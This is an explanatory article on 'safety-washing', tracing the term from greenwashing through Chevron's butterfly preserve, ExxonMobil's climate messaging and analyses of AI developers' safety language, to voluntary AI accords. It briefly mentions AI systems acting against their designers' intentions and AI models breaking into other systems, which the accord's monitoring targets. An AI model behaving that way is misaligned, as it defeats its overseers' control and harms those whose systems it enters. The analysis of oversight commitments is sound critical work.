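# Safety-washing: telling corporate safety rhetoric from real risk reduction

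## What safety-washing means and where the idea comes from

Safety-washing (also spelled "safetywashing") means presenting a company, product or piece of research as safer, or more committed to safety, than it is. The term comes up mostly in arguments about frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of these companies say their models could do great harm and that they are working to prevent it, but outsiders have few ways to check how careful they are. The word is based on "greenwashing", the older term for misleading environmental claims of the same kind. Adam Scholl, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), proposed it in a 2022 essay.

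### The Chevron preserve

The grounds of Chevron's refinery at El Segundo, on the coast of Los Angeles County, include a patch of old sand dune where an endangered butterfly, the El Segundo blue, still breeds. According to Scholl, Chevron spends little on this two-acre preserve and has spent many millions on television advertisements that present it as evidence of good stewardship. The advertisements were part of a campaign called "People Do", which started in 1985. *Perception is Reality*, in E Magazine, quotes one that praises people for watching over little things "so we don't lose sight of the big picture". Critics of the campaign have put the upkeep of the preserve at about $5,000 and the spending on "People Do" at $5 million to $10 million. They also object that the law already required many of the good deeds it advertised.

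Scholl did not fully trust the story. He had traced it to Joshua Karliner's book *The Corporate Planet*, which seemed unfriendly to Chevron in the parts he sampled, and he wrote that he would not be stunned if the claim were misleading. The figures passed his rough check, and he confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist. His caution was reasonable, because Karliner headed CorpWatch, a group that campaigns against corporate misconduct. CorpWatch published an extract from the book as Karliner's *A Brief History of Greenwash*. In it, he reports that Chevron also showed the "People Do" advertisements in Russia, where the company faced public opposition to its drilling plans.

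The butterflies themselves fared better than the anecdote suggests. Chevron says in a fact sheet titled *el segundo blue butterfly* that an amateur collector found the insect on refinery land in 1975, a year before it joined the endangered species list, and that the company soon put up a six-foot fence topped with barbed wire. The fence was not enough to save the colony, because weeds were choking the wild buckwheat on which the butterfly depends for its whole life cycle. Chevron brought in an entomologist, Richard Arnold, who collected seed in 1981 and raised 600 plants for transplanting in October 1983. The company says more than 15,000 have been planted since then.

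A company's fact sheet is weak evidence of its own good works, so the butterfly counts matter more. *El Segundo blue*, by the Center for Biological Diversity, gives estimates for the site. The Center is an environmental advocacy group with no obvious reason to flatter an oil company. It puts the colony at about 2,000 butterflies between 1965 and 1976, 681 in 1979, 400 in 1986, and 5,000 to 7,000 in 1996. Following the federal recovery plan of 1998, it attributes the rise to intensive management. The earlier fall may have had several causes, possibly including the research itself, since entomologists repeatedly crossed the small site, caught and released adults by a method that can injure them, and removed 839 larvae for study. The timing is still awkward for Chevron, which featured the sanctuary in an advertisement in 1986, the year of the lowest estimate.

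Later evidence is more mixed. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *5-Year Review El Segundo Blue Butterfly* (2021) reported that the preserve covered only 1.3 acres and that butterfly counts there had ranged from dozens to a few thousand. The buckwheat was declining as the plants aged and invasive species crowded them. The Service kept the butterfly on the endangered list. In *A Pathway to Recovery for the El Segundo Blue Butterfly (Euphilotes allyni)* (2025), Caro, Fu and colleagues, a student team at the University of California, Los Angeles, working for the Service, rated the site high for both its habitat and its prospects for a stable or growing population. They rated its legal protection weak but warned that they lacked the information to be sure. They had to judge the plants from outside the property line, and Chevron never fully answered their questions.

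These sources also give reasons to be cautious about the numbers. Caro and colleagues found that different survey methods at the site produced very different totals, so the counts show a rise after 1986 but not its exact size. Arnold prepared the monitoring reports for Chevron that both the students and the Service cite, and he had also advised on the planting, so he was measuring a result he had helped produce. That does not make his counts wrong.

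The conservation was probably real, so the remaining greenwashing charge is about proportion. On its *what we do* page, Chevron says the refinery covers about 1,000 acres and can process 290,000 barrels of crude oil a day. In the same passage, it calls itself a responsible caretaker of land and environment and cites the butterflies. The butterfly plot covers only one or two acres, which is too little to judge how Chevron treats the other thousand. The company also describes its site as "one of the only two remaining preserves in the world" for the species, but by 2021 the Fish and Wildlife Service had records of the butterfly from six areas, including a state ecological reserve and a nature preserve at Palos Verdes. The web page is undated and may be old.

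### From greenwashing to safety-washing

*The Means and End of Greenwash* (Lyon and Montgomery, 2015) defines greenwash as communication that "misleads people into forming overly positive beliefs" about an organisation's environmental practices or products. Scholl applied the idea to AI alignment. He argued that the field was attracting money, attention and people, and that as it grew, more people would have reason to portray themselves or their projects as more alignment-friendly than they are. His example was a new company that planned to train AI models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". He understood the company to be arguing that the work would gather feedback about what people want, which alignment needs. He guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but added that he had not spoken to anyone at the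 company and might be missing something.

Lizka Vaintrob had drafted a post on the same subject before she noticed Scholl's. On her definition, a company is safety-washing when it gives people the false belief that what it sells or does is safe, or that it ranks safety high among its concerns. Her list of tactics is more concrete than the definition:

- A company can pick whichever approach to safety is most convenient for it and concentrate on that.
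- It can say "safety" and mean other qualities that the public might want, such as a model that is unbiased and not hateful.
- It can start or enlarge a safety team and feature the team in the press, while giving it little power.
- It can promote the idea that worries about AI safety are crazy.

The last item differs from the others because a company that ridicules the worry isn't claiming to be safe. But the ridicule serves the same purpose by lowering the standard that others will hold the company to.

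One reader objected to the item about bias, arguing that making present systems less harmful is a sensible part of making future ones less harmful, and that the new word could be used to attack anyone who prefers a different approach. A researcher who finds the arguments that AI could cause human extinction weak, and who works on faulty medical software, is working on AI safety in the plain sense of the words and isn't pretending otherwise. Vaintrob partly agreed, but still wanted to distinguish the developer who finds the larger problem too hard, turns to bias because it is tractable, and lets the public believe that the larger problem is under control. Both liked a narrower phrase, "existential safety", for the risk of catastrophe on the largest scale.

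Vaintrob expected safety-washing to cause four harms. First, it creates confusion, because terms lose their meaning and people misdirect their efforts, as when those who want to help the climate end up reusing hotel towels. Second, people accidentally do harm by working for or funding companies they would have avoided had they known what those companies do. Third, a false sense of security leads everyone to prepare less than they should. Fourth, companies have less reason to pay for real safety work when the public already approves of them for claiming to be safe.

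She offered these as expectations and did not test them. The closest thing to data in her post comes from animal farming, where a survey by the marketing firm C.O.nxt found that welfare and "natural" claims on packaging made more than half of consumers more inclined to buy. This supports her point about incentives, at least by analogy, because the label attracts buyers whether or not the farm has changed.

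Neither writer was necessarily the first to use the word. One person who had worked on AI ethics recalled, in a reply to Scholl, that "safety-washing" was already familiar in that community in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps on Slack. Several people may well have coined the word independently, since it is easy to form from "greenwashing".

People now use "safety-washing" in two senses that call for different evidence. For a company, the test is whether its statements match its conduct: how much it spends on safety, what its safety staff can block, and whether it keeps its promises. For a paper or research project, the term means presenting work that mainly makes AI systems more capable as safety work, and the test is whether the result reduces any danger that would not have shrunk anyway. Richard Ren and colleagues used the word in this second sense in the title of a 2024 study of safety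 benchmarks.

Dan Hendrycks's research group had tried to curb the practice with the "X-Risk Sheet", a questionnaire in which researchers explain how their work reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. One critic compared it to the ethics forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline, and predicted that more researchers would learn from it to talk about safety when they had nothing to say. A defender who worked for Hendrycks agreed that people would exploit questionnaires, but thought vague talk was even easier to exploit, because critics can at least challenge a specific written claim.

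Safety-washing is distinct from two related terms, ethics-washing and AI washing. Ethics-washing means displaying principles, pledges or advisory boards to look ethical, without binding controls to back them up. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) defines AI washing as exaggerating or inventing the AI in a product or service. AI washing therefore overstates what the technology can do, whereas safety-washing overstates the care its makers take.

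### Whether it takes an intent to deceive

Elsayed treats AI washing as a form of strategic deception, so it requires intent. Lyon and Montgomery define greenwash by its effect on the audience, regardless of the speaker's intent. Scholl's position is close to theirs. He wrote that the central cases of greenwashing involve deception, but he also discussed hotel bathroom signs that ask guests to reuse their towels. He guessed that these signs do a little net good and was sure that some of the people who put them up earnestly care. He also suspected that hotels would care less about wasted water if utilities were cheaper.

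In a later exchange between people in the AI safety field, one of them went further and described safety-washing as safety research at an AI company that the firm's financial and reputational interests have substantially skewed. By this definition, nobody has to lie. The researchers make mistakes that tend to favour the company, and the process behind this may be subconscious or spread across many people. The other person was surprised because they had understood the word differently. A third suggested, half in jest, "safetywishing" for the accidental kind. Someone else replied that sincerity does not remove responsibility, and that a scientist who provides cover for a tobacco company is responsible for doing so even if he has persuaded himself that the work is fine.

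People can safety-wash without lying. One of Scholl's readers, who had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, admitted that he had come to think he was seeking something that looked like a contribution to AI safety, with only a strained account of how it would make AI safer. Most of the people he talked to in the field seemed to him to make similar errors.

The definition at the head of this section therefore leaves out intent. Intent is hard for outsiders to establish, while a gap between claim and practice can show up in budgets, test reports and broken promises. The harms on Vaintrob's list also follow whether or not anyone meant to mislead. But most people hear "washing" as an accusation of dishonesty, so anyone who uses the word without proof of intent should say that the charge is overstatement, and should be able to name the practice that would have justified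 the claim.

### Decoupling

Oil companies have made many of their claims through corporate social responsibility (CSR), the voluntary programmes and reports that cover a company's social and environmental effects. Cherry and Sneirson, in *Chevron, Greenwashing, and the Myth of “Green Oil Companies”*, call the hollow version "faux" CSR. Such programmes can help a company keep its legitimacy, the general belief that it acts properly and should be allowed to continue. Frontier AI developers publish documents that can serve the same purpose. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is a report, published with a model, on the model's tests and safeguards. Either may guide real decisions or have little to do with them.

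The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan called a lasting gap of this kind decoupling. They argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society regards them as marks of a properly run body, whether or not they help with the work. The structures then get in the way of the work or contradict one another. Dropping them would lose the organisation approval, and following them would make it less efficient, so it often keeps them on paper, lets daily activity diverge from them, and avoids close inspection of the difference.

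Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling in 2012. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule but does not follow it. Elsayed gives the example of a company that publishes a pledge on AI ethics but has no internal policy, board or audit to carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation follows the rule, but the rule does little to achieve its purpose. Chevron's fence shows how this can start. The fence kept people out, but by Chevron's own account, weeds kept crowding out the buckwheat inside. Chevron noticed and changed its method, which closed the gap. The decoupling would have lasted if Chevron had kept reporting the intact fence as proof that the butterflies were safe.

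The two forms call for different checks. An auditor can expose policy–practice decoupling by comparing a developer's safety framework with its records, for instance to see whether the promised tests took place before a model's release. But a developer that ran every promised test would pass this audit even if the tests had no bearing on the accident people fear. Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling to become more common as demands for audits and public reporting grow, because such demands push organisations to carry out their policies even where nobody has shown that the policies work.

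## How safety language earns acceptance for a business

An organisation often keeps a policy on paper because it would lose approval by dropping it. Legitimacy theory tries to explain how a company wins that approval and what it gains from it. In this account, someone first questions what the company does, as when residents ask whether a refinery is poisoning them or parents ask whether a chatbot is harming their children. The company then answers in terms its audience already values, such as jobs, good stewardship or national security. If the answer satisfies people, they let the company continue by buying the product, granting the permit or no longer asking for a new law.

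The goodwill can outlast the original dispute. People are slower to suspect negligence in a company they regard as proper, so past approval protects it when something goes wrong. The theory applies to honest companies too, since they also have to explain themselves. But the audience mostly hears a company's explanation and sees little of what it does. A company can therefore gain the same acceptance by improving its conduct or by describing it better, and describing it better usually costs less.

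### Three kinds of acceptance

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), a review of research on organisations, distinguishes pragmatic, moral and cognitive legitimacy by the reason an audience accepts an organisation.

Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. ExxonMobil appealed to that self-interest in a 2009 newspaper advertisement, which reminded readers that energy lights their homes, fuels their transport and raises living standards (quoted in Supran and Oreskes, 2021, *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*). OpenAI made a similar appeal on its website when it told business customers that, by default, it does not train its models on their data (De, Lima and Zou, 2026, *What is Safety?*). A customer can accept either message without judging whether the company is good.

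A company has moral legitimacy when people believe it does what is right. In 1999, Mobil announced that it would extend its support for a tree-planting programme, and called itself "a citizen of many lands". OpenAI states in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", the language of a trustee who must put someone else's interests first.

A company has cognitive legitimacy when people take it for granted without evaluating it. ExxonMobil told readers in 2007 that coal, oil and gas would remain "indispensable" to meeting the growth in energy demand through 2030. In its charter, OpenAI makes a comparable argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. The company says it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to deal with AGI's effects on society, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be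 enough. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to ask whether OpenAI should be building such systems. Cognitive legitimacy is therefore especially valuable to a company whose main product is in dispute.

### What ExxonMobil wrote in public and in private

Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, both then at Harvard University, wanted to know how ExxonMobil had shaped the public's view of climate change by favouring some words and avoiding others. They compared 180 documents of three kinds:

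- 32 internal company documents from 1977 to 2002
- 72 peer-reviewed papers from 1982 to 2014, each with at least one company employee among its authors
- 76 advertorials from 1972 to 2009, which are paid advertisements written like opinion columns, all from the New York Times

The researchers read 1,448 advertorials and kept those that took a position on whether climate change is real, human-caused, serious or solvable. Exxon and Mobil merged at the end of 1999, so the earlier advertorials are Mobil's and the later ones are ExxonMobil's.

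A program then counted every word and every phrase of up to five words and gave each a frequency score, which is the share of the term's use that falls in one group of documents, adjusted for the groups' different lengths. "Demand", for example, appears 40 times in the 34,141 words of the advertorials and 21 times in the 69,802 words of the internal documents. Those are rates of 1.17 and 0.30 per thousand words, so its score is 1.17 / (1.17 + 0.30), or 0.80. Scores range from 0, for a term that appears only in the internal documents, to 1, for a term that appears only in the advertorials.

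The weakness of this score is that a word used once in the whole collection gets an extreme value. Supran and Oreskes therefore also used a log-likelihood ratio, which takes account of how much evidence there is. It compares the observed counts (O) with the counts to expect (E) if both groups used the word at the same rate:

G² = 2 × Σ O × ln(O / E)

If "demand" were equally common in both sets of documents, about 20 of its 61 uses would be in the advertorials and 41 in the internal documents. Instead, 40 are in the advertorials and 21 in the internal documents, a difference too large to put down to chance (G² of about 27).

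Single words are a poor guide to subject matter, so the two researchers added a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation. It treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities, then searches for the topics that best explain which words appear together. The researchers don't choose the topics in advance, but they name them afterwards. The most distinctive topic in the advertorials combined energy, technology, efficiency, demand and risk. In the internal and academic documents, it combined carbon dioxide, the atmosphere, temperature and fossil fuels. Supran and Oreskes used these results to guide their own reading of the advertorials for "frames". These are ways of selecting parts of a subject that suggest what the problem is, who caused it and what to do.

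The clearest change was in the use of the word "risk". Before the merger it appeared three times in the advertorials, and only one of those uses concerned climate change or greenhouse gases. From 2000 onwards the company mentioned climate risks 46 times, about once per advertorial. The term "global warming" almost disappeared. Mobil had used "climate change" three times as often as "global warming", and the merged company used it 34 times as often.

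Calling climate change a risk lets a company sound concerned without conceding that it is already happening, because a risk is something that might happen. In ExxonMobil's citizenship report for 2005, a member of the public asks why the company won't recognise that climate change is real. ExxonMobil replies that it "recognizes the risk of climate change and its potential impact". Supran and Oreskes compare this with the tobacco industry, where Reynolds was training recruits in 1996 to describe smoking to the press as "a risk factor" but "not a proven cause".

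The other pattern concerned who causes emissions. "Consumers" appears 21 times in the advertorials and never in the internal documents, while "fossil fuel combustion" appears once in the advertorials and 48 times in the internal documents. An internal memo from 1982 linked Exxon's main business to the rise in carbon dioxide. In 2007 the company advised newspaper readers to heat their homes efficiently and improve their gas mileage. Supran and Oreskes accept that consumer demand is a real part of the problem, but they object to the emphasis on it, which can mislead readers even when every sentence is true.

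They call the result the "Fossil Fuel Savior" frame. In it, climate change is an uncertain risk, and energy companies merely supply what people demand. Wind and solar power are supposedly too small to meet that demand, so fossil fuels must continue, and their benefits are certain while their costs are only possible. In this account, customers are responsible because they knew of the risk and bought the fuel anyway, and the industry will supply the technology that eventually solves the problem.

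Some of the word counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because an advertisement and a scientific memo would differ even if an entirely honest company wrote both. For example, "et al." appears 4,001 times in the academic papers and never in the advertorials, but that difference doesn't mislead anyone. The contrast is also partly between two companies, since the internal documents were Exxon's and the older advertorials were Mobil's. The finding about "risk" is stronger because it compares advertorials with other advertorials. Supran and Oreskes also report that the emphasis on demand recurs in the merged company's main climate reports from 2002 to 2019, which helps address the problem of comparing two companies.

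ExxonMobil spokesperson Casey Norton rejected the study as part of a litigation strategy against energy companies, in a statement that appeared in Scientific American's *Exxon Mobil’s Messaging Shifted Blame for Warming to Consumers*. He said that Oreskes was on retainer with Sher Edling, a law firm that represents many of the plaintiffs in climate suits, and had not disclosed it. He also objected that the Rockefeller Family Fund, which he said was helping to finance the litigation, had paid for the research, and that the method resembled a "discredited" one from Supran and Oreskes's 2017 study. The two replied that Sher Edling had neither funded nor reviewed any of their research and had never discussed their work on ExxonMobil with them, so they had no conflict to disclose. They did not say whether Oreskes was on retainer.

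Many readers would want to know about such a retainer. The paper does acknowledge the Rockefeller money. Neither the retainer nor the funding changes the word counts, which other researchers can repeat because the authors published a catalogue of the documents and offer the text and code on request. The frames depend more on judgement, so it matters more there that the authors had already concluded in 2017 that the company misled the public.

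It is harder to show that the language won ExxonMobil any acceptance. Supran and Oreskes point to a 2018 climate case against five oil companies, in which a lawyer for Chevron argued that energy use, not oil production, drives emissions. The judge dismissed the case and asked whether it would be fair to "ignore our own responsibility in the use of fossil fuels". They also cite an experiment by Palm and colleagues, in which messages about individual behaviour made people less willing to change their own habits or to support candidates who favour climate action. Both examples fit the theory, but neither links the effect to an advertorial, and the judge could have reached the same view without reading one.

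Other oil companies wrote similarly. Supran and Oreskes cite Jaworska's 2018 study of CSR reports from the world's major oil corporations. She found that "risk" became one of the words most often used alongside "climate change" in the late 2000s. The companies also presented energy demand as the cause of emissions, which shifted responsibility to others. Jaworska observed that this portrays the industry as a victim of climate change rather than a contributor to it.

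### From climate leadership to energy security

The terms that an audience values can change, and a company that wants to keep its room then has to change its answer. Clean Creatives' *Toxic Accounts* describes such a change at BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell. The study covers 1,859 pieces of campaign material from 2020 to 2024, including advertisements, social media posts, press releases and executives' speeches. It divides the period into four phases:

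- In 2021 the companies presented themselves as climate leaders.
- In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, they turned to energy security.
- In 2023 they argued for expanding fossil fuels and cutting emissions together.
- In 2024 they told people that they could not live without fossil fuels.

In 2021, for example, BP's chief executive, Bernard Looney, spoke up for "greening companies", meaning those that were not yet green but had plans to be. In 2022 BP campaigned on "Backing Britain" with home-grown energy, and in 2023 its slogan was "And, Not Or", meaning oil and gas as well as lower-carbon energy.

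Clean Creatives is a campaign group that presses public relations and advertising firms to stop working with fossil fuel clients, according to Northeastern University's *Big oil has moved on from greenwashing. Here's the new playbook*. The group began with the hypothesis that greenwashing was no longer the industry's main message and reported stronger support for it than expected. Its research partner gathered the material with a customised version of ChatGPT. The group and its partner then analysed the material separately, and Clean Creatives published its own interpretation. Their key themes overlapped in only one area, which is poor agreement for a study whose result depends on how people classify advertisements.

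The group also dates the second phase to the invasion of Ukraine, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the change followed its own timetable, independent of politics. Eco-Business asked the companies for comment, but its article, *Oil majors shifting from greenwashing to fossil fuel advocacy, advertising study finds*, includes no reply.

The broad direction is still believable because the slogans are public and can be read in order. In Suchman's terms, the companies relied less on moral legitimacy and more on pragmatic and cognitive legitimacy. Promising to lead on climate was a bid for moral approval, while secure supply appealed to self-interest and "you can't live without us" discouraged people from questioning the companies at all. The later messages were more candid in one respect. In its 2023 scripts, BP admitted that "today we're mostly in oil and gas", which is hard to call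 greenwashing. But a company can seek acceptance just as actively after it stops claiming to be green.

### How AI developers write about safety

Frontier AI developers have been seeking acceptance for a much shorter time, and there is less research on their language. De, Lima and Zou studied 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, choosing these companies because market-share figures showed that their chatbots were widely used. They used Google to search each company's website for the words harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They kept the top 25 results for each company after removing duplicates, irrelevant pages and anything by outside authors. The set, completed by July 2025, contained 38 news-style updates, 28 opinion or perspective pieces, and 9 help and research documents.

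De and colleagues used critical discourse analysis, a close-reading method for studying how language makes an arrangement of power seem natural. One researcher read a random sample and drafted a list of codes, or labels for passages, such as "developer responsibility" or "enforcement limitations". She refined the list with a second researcher. Both then independently coded five more documents per company and revised the list again. They repeated this exercise twice before the first researcher coded the whole set. A further round of coding covered how the companies wrote, such as their use of metaphor.

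De and colleagues' main finding depends on the difference between responsibility and accountability, which people often treat as the same. They use responsibility to mean a duty to prevent future harm, and accountability to mean an obligation to explain and justify harm that has happened. The companies wrote a great deal about responsibility and assigned it to many parties. OpenAI called on policymakers to work with AI providers, Anthropic wrote "we know we can't do this work alone", and Google expected users to guard against trusting a system more than it deserves. But De and colleagues found little about who would face consequences when a model hurt someone.

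This resembles ExxonMobil's use of "demand". Users do misuse chatbots, and governments do have a role in making them safe, just as drivers do burn petrol. But a company can name so many responsible parties that nobody in particular has to answer for the result. The companies also called for limited regulation. Anthropic wanted rules to be as "surgical" as possible, and Google urged governments to be cautious about changing liability law. However, Google also wrote that it would be undemocratic to let companies set the standards for some uses of AI with very large effects on society.

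De and colleagues read nearly everything in the documents as a claim to authority. They interpret naming experts as a display of competence, and asking for help or admitting uncertainty as a way to look open while keeping control. Each reading is plausible, but together they make it hard to imagine what a developer could write about safety that would count as innocent. The study also has no internal documents, so it cannot compare OpenAI's private and public statements the way Supran and Oreskes compared ExxonMobil's.

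Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words where De and colleagues interpreted them. They collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website, published between December 2015 and July 2025, and 30 research publications. They grouped related words into 75 concepts and tracked each one by year. Three of the counts for the web articles show the pattern:

| Concept | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
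|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 13 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 2 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles (3.8 per cent) used "ethics" or a related word. The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer, and the word appeared there because it was in his old job title at Uber. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven mentioned ethics in the text. The word was more common in the company's research papers, appearing in 31 of the 180 that Wilfley and colleagues reviewed.

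The steep rise in "safety" partly reflects how much OpenAI was publishing, because the table gives raw counts and not rates. The ratio between the words within a single year is more informative, and in 2024 it was about 98 to one. The counts also combine different meanings of the same word. Uses of "policy" rose from 11 in 2016 to 143 in 2017, probably because a policy in machine learning is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. The counts also miss discussions of bias or fairness that don't use the word "ethics".

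Wilfley and colleagues connect the pattern to ethics-washing, citing earlier research which argues that companies prefer procedural words such as "safety" and "trust" to openly political ones. "Safety" does suggest a technical problem that engineers can solve, whereas "ethics" or "justice" can start an argument about who should decide. The counts fit that explanation, but they would fit equally well if a company had come to believe that catastrophic accidents were its most serious problem and wrote accordingly.

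Discourse analysis cannot settle which it was, because it examines a company's words and not the quality of the practice behind them. OpenAI wrote that it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release. That sentence would read the same whether the work was excellent or nearly useless. To tell the difference, someone would have to look at the tests, or at least compare the words with the company's spending and staffing. De and colleagues acknowledge that they studied how companies communicate, not everything they do internally, and suggest that later researchers observe developers at work.

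### Playing danger down and playing it up

Both industries talk constantly about risk, but ExxonMobil used the word to make an established harm sound uncertain, while AI developers use it to make an uncertain harm sound serious. In the documents that De and colleagues collected, Anthropic warns that terrorists or states could use AI to create biological weapons, and that AI systems could act against their designers' intentions. It compares testing AI to monitoring radiation at nuclear power stations and flight-testing new aircraft. Google looks back at how the world dealt with genetic engineering and nuclear technology.

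A company can benefit from warning that its product is dangerous if the warning also persuades people that only experts can manage the danger and that the company has those experts. OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee and named its members and outside advisers, including a retired US Army general among the advisers. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to keep the company to its public mission, and announced the head of a national security think tank as a new trustee. People like these appear more necessary when the danger is greater. Oil companies could not easily have made this argument about climate change, because the obvious remedy was to burn less of their product, which didn't require their expertise.

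Blame may also help explain the difference. The journalist Steve Coll, whom Supran and Oreskes quote, reported that ExxonMobil wanted to move closer to the scientific consensus without admitting that its earlier positions had been wrong, since an admission "might open a door to lawsuits". A company that warns of a future AI catastrophe runs much less of that risk, because it isn't admitting to any harm it has already done. Critics whom De and colleagues cite go further, arguing that talk of distant catastrophe distracts from present harms such as misinformation and deepening inequality.

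The warnings may still be true. A developer who sincerely believed that AI could help someone build a biological weapon would want to tell people, and would probably use the same comparisons. Unlike the ridicule on Vaintrob's list of tactics, a public warning also has drawbacks for the company, because it leads others to hold the company to a higher standard and gives regulators a reason to step in.

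The contrast between the industries is also only partial. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Congress that the benefits of the company's tools so far "vastly outweigh the risks". ExxonMobil advertised its support for climate research at Stanford and MIT and presented technology as the main route to a solution, so it too offered itself as an expert manager.

An AI developer can engage in safety-washing while describing the harm vividly, so people who learned to spot greenwashing from the oil industry will often miss it, because they may be looking for a company that denies the harm. A better test is whether a developer that compares AI to nuclear power or aircraft accepts similar restraints. Outside inspectors can shut down a nuclear power station, and a new aircraft model cannot carry paying passengers just because the maker's own engineers are satisfied with the test flights.

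## How voluntary promises can weaken the case for binding rules

Where no law restrains an industry, companies often write their own rules, which they can change and cannot be fined for breaking. These rules can make a law less likely. People tend to support a new law when they think a problem is serious and nobody is dealing with it. If the industry announces a voluntary programme, some voters will conclude that the problem is being handled, some campaigners will move on to other targets, and officials will have less reason to start a political fight.

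Whether a company saves money by using a voluntary programme to head off a law depends on how likely the law was to pass. Suppose a law would cost the company $100 million and has a 50 per cent chance of passing, so the expected loss is $50 million. A voluntary programme that costs $10 million and cuts the chance to 30 per cent brings the expected loss down to $40 million, including the cost of the programme. If the law had only a 5 per cent chance of passing, the same programme would cost more than it could save.

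*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a company, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator who may step in. Without the regulator, the option to self-regulate hurts the company, because activists will keep up a costly boycott to push it into doing so. With the regulator present, the option helps the company, which regulates itself to head off public rules.

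Voluntary promises that prevent a law can still benefit the public. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* cites research suggesting that self-regulation can be cheaper to arrange than a law. But the benefits may be smaller than those of government regulation, and they depend on the company making a genuine effort.

### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

The most direct evidence for the mechanism comes from Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018, in print 2019). Their experiments, which covered six environmental issues, tested whether people still wanted stricter government rules when companies had a voluntary environmental programme. The participants came from three groups that demand environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. The conservation group Audubon helped the researchers reach the activists.

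Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much tougher government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. This makes sense, because a promise from the whole industry looks more like a law than a promise from a single company, which leaves its competitors free to carry on as before.

The result is more surprising for activists and officials than for ordinary voters, who might take a company's programme at face value. Activists follow these issues closely, and officials know how rules work. Malhotra also described the idea in an article for Stanford GSB (2019), his business school, suggesting that stock market circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall sharply, might head off a tax.

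These effects may run in the same direction for AI but differ in size. After decades of experience with pollution, people have some idea of what a serious effort to reduce it looks like, but few could say whether a promise to test an AI model for dangerous capabilities is modest or demanding. That might make such promises more persuasive, though people who already distrust AI companies might discount anything they promise. The effects might also weaken over a real campaign for a law, because experiments record what people say soon after learning about a programme, while a campaign lasts for months and gives the industry's opponents time to explain why the programme is too weak.

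### BP and the Washington carbon fee

A company can also support regulation in general while opposing a specific proposal. BP publicly favoured putting a price on carbon emissions, but in 2018 it gave about $13 million to the campaign against Initiative 1631, a Washington State ballot measure that would have introduced a carbon fee starting at $15 per tonne in 2020. BP owned the state's largest refinery, so the fee would have affected it directly. Voters rejected the measure.

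BP said it still wanted a carbon price but that this one was badly designed, partly because it exempted some large emitters. The measure did exempt them, and in 2021 BP supported a different Washington law that capped emissions and made companies, including BP's own refinery, buy permits. But the state had no carbon price in the meantime, and a voter who had heard only BP's general statements would not have guessed which side it was funding in 2018.

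A company can nearly always find a flaw in a particular bill, and sometimes the flaw is serious. Its objection is more believable if the company names an alternative it would accept and later supports it.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

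- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" and the text leaves open turning the four steps into law later. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had promised to. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying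 so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents involving AI models. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

The agreement resembles the voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023, which included security testing and some third-party oversight. The Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) pointed out that those commitments didn't settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

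The 2026 accord has since become more specific. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. Deadlines make it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise, but each company still hires its own auditor, and no law penalises it for missing a deadline.

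The accord fits parts of the pre-emption story well. Trump told reporters there was wide agreement on "self-regulation". Earlier that day, he had said the government would not support calls for guardrails, according to an Associated Press report from that afternoon. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Most of the best-known American frontier developers signed, and Malhotra and colleagues saw the strongest effects when participation was broad. However, Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among the attendees who did not sign.

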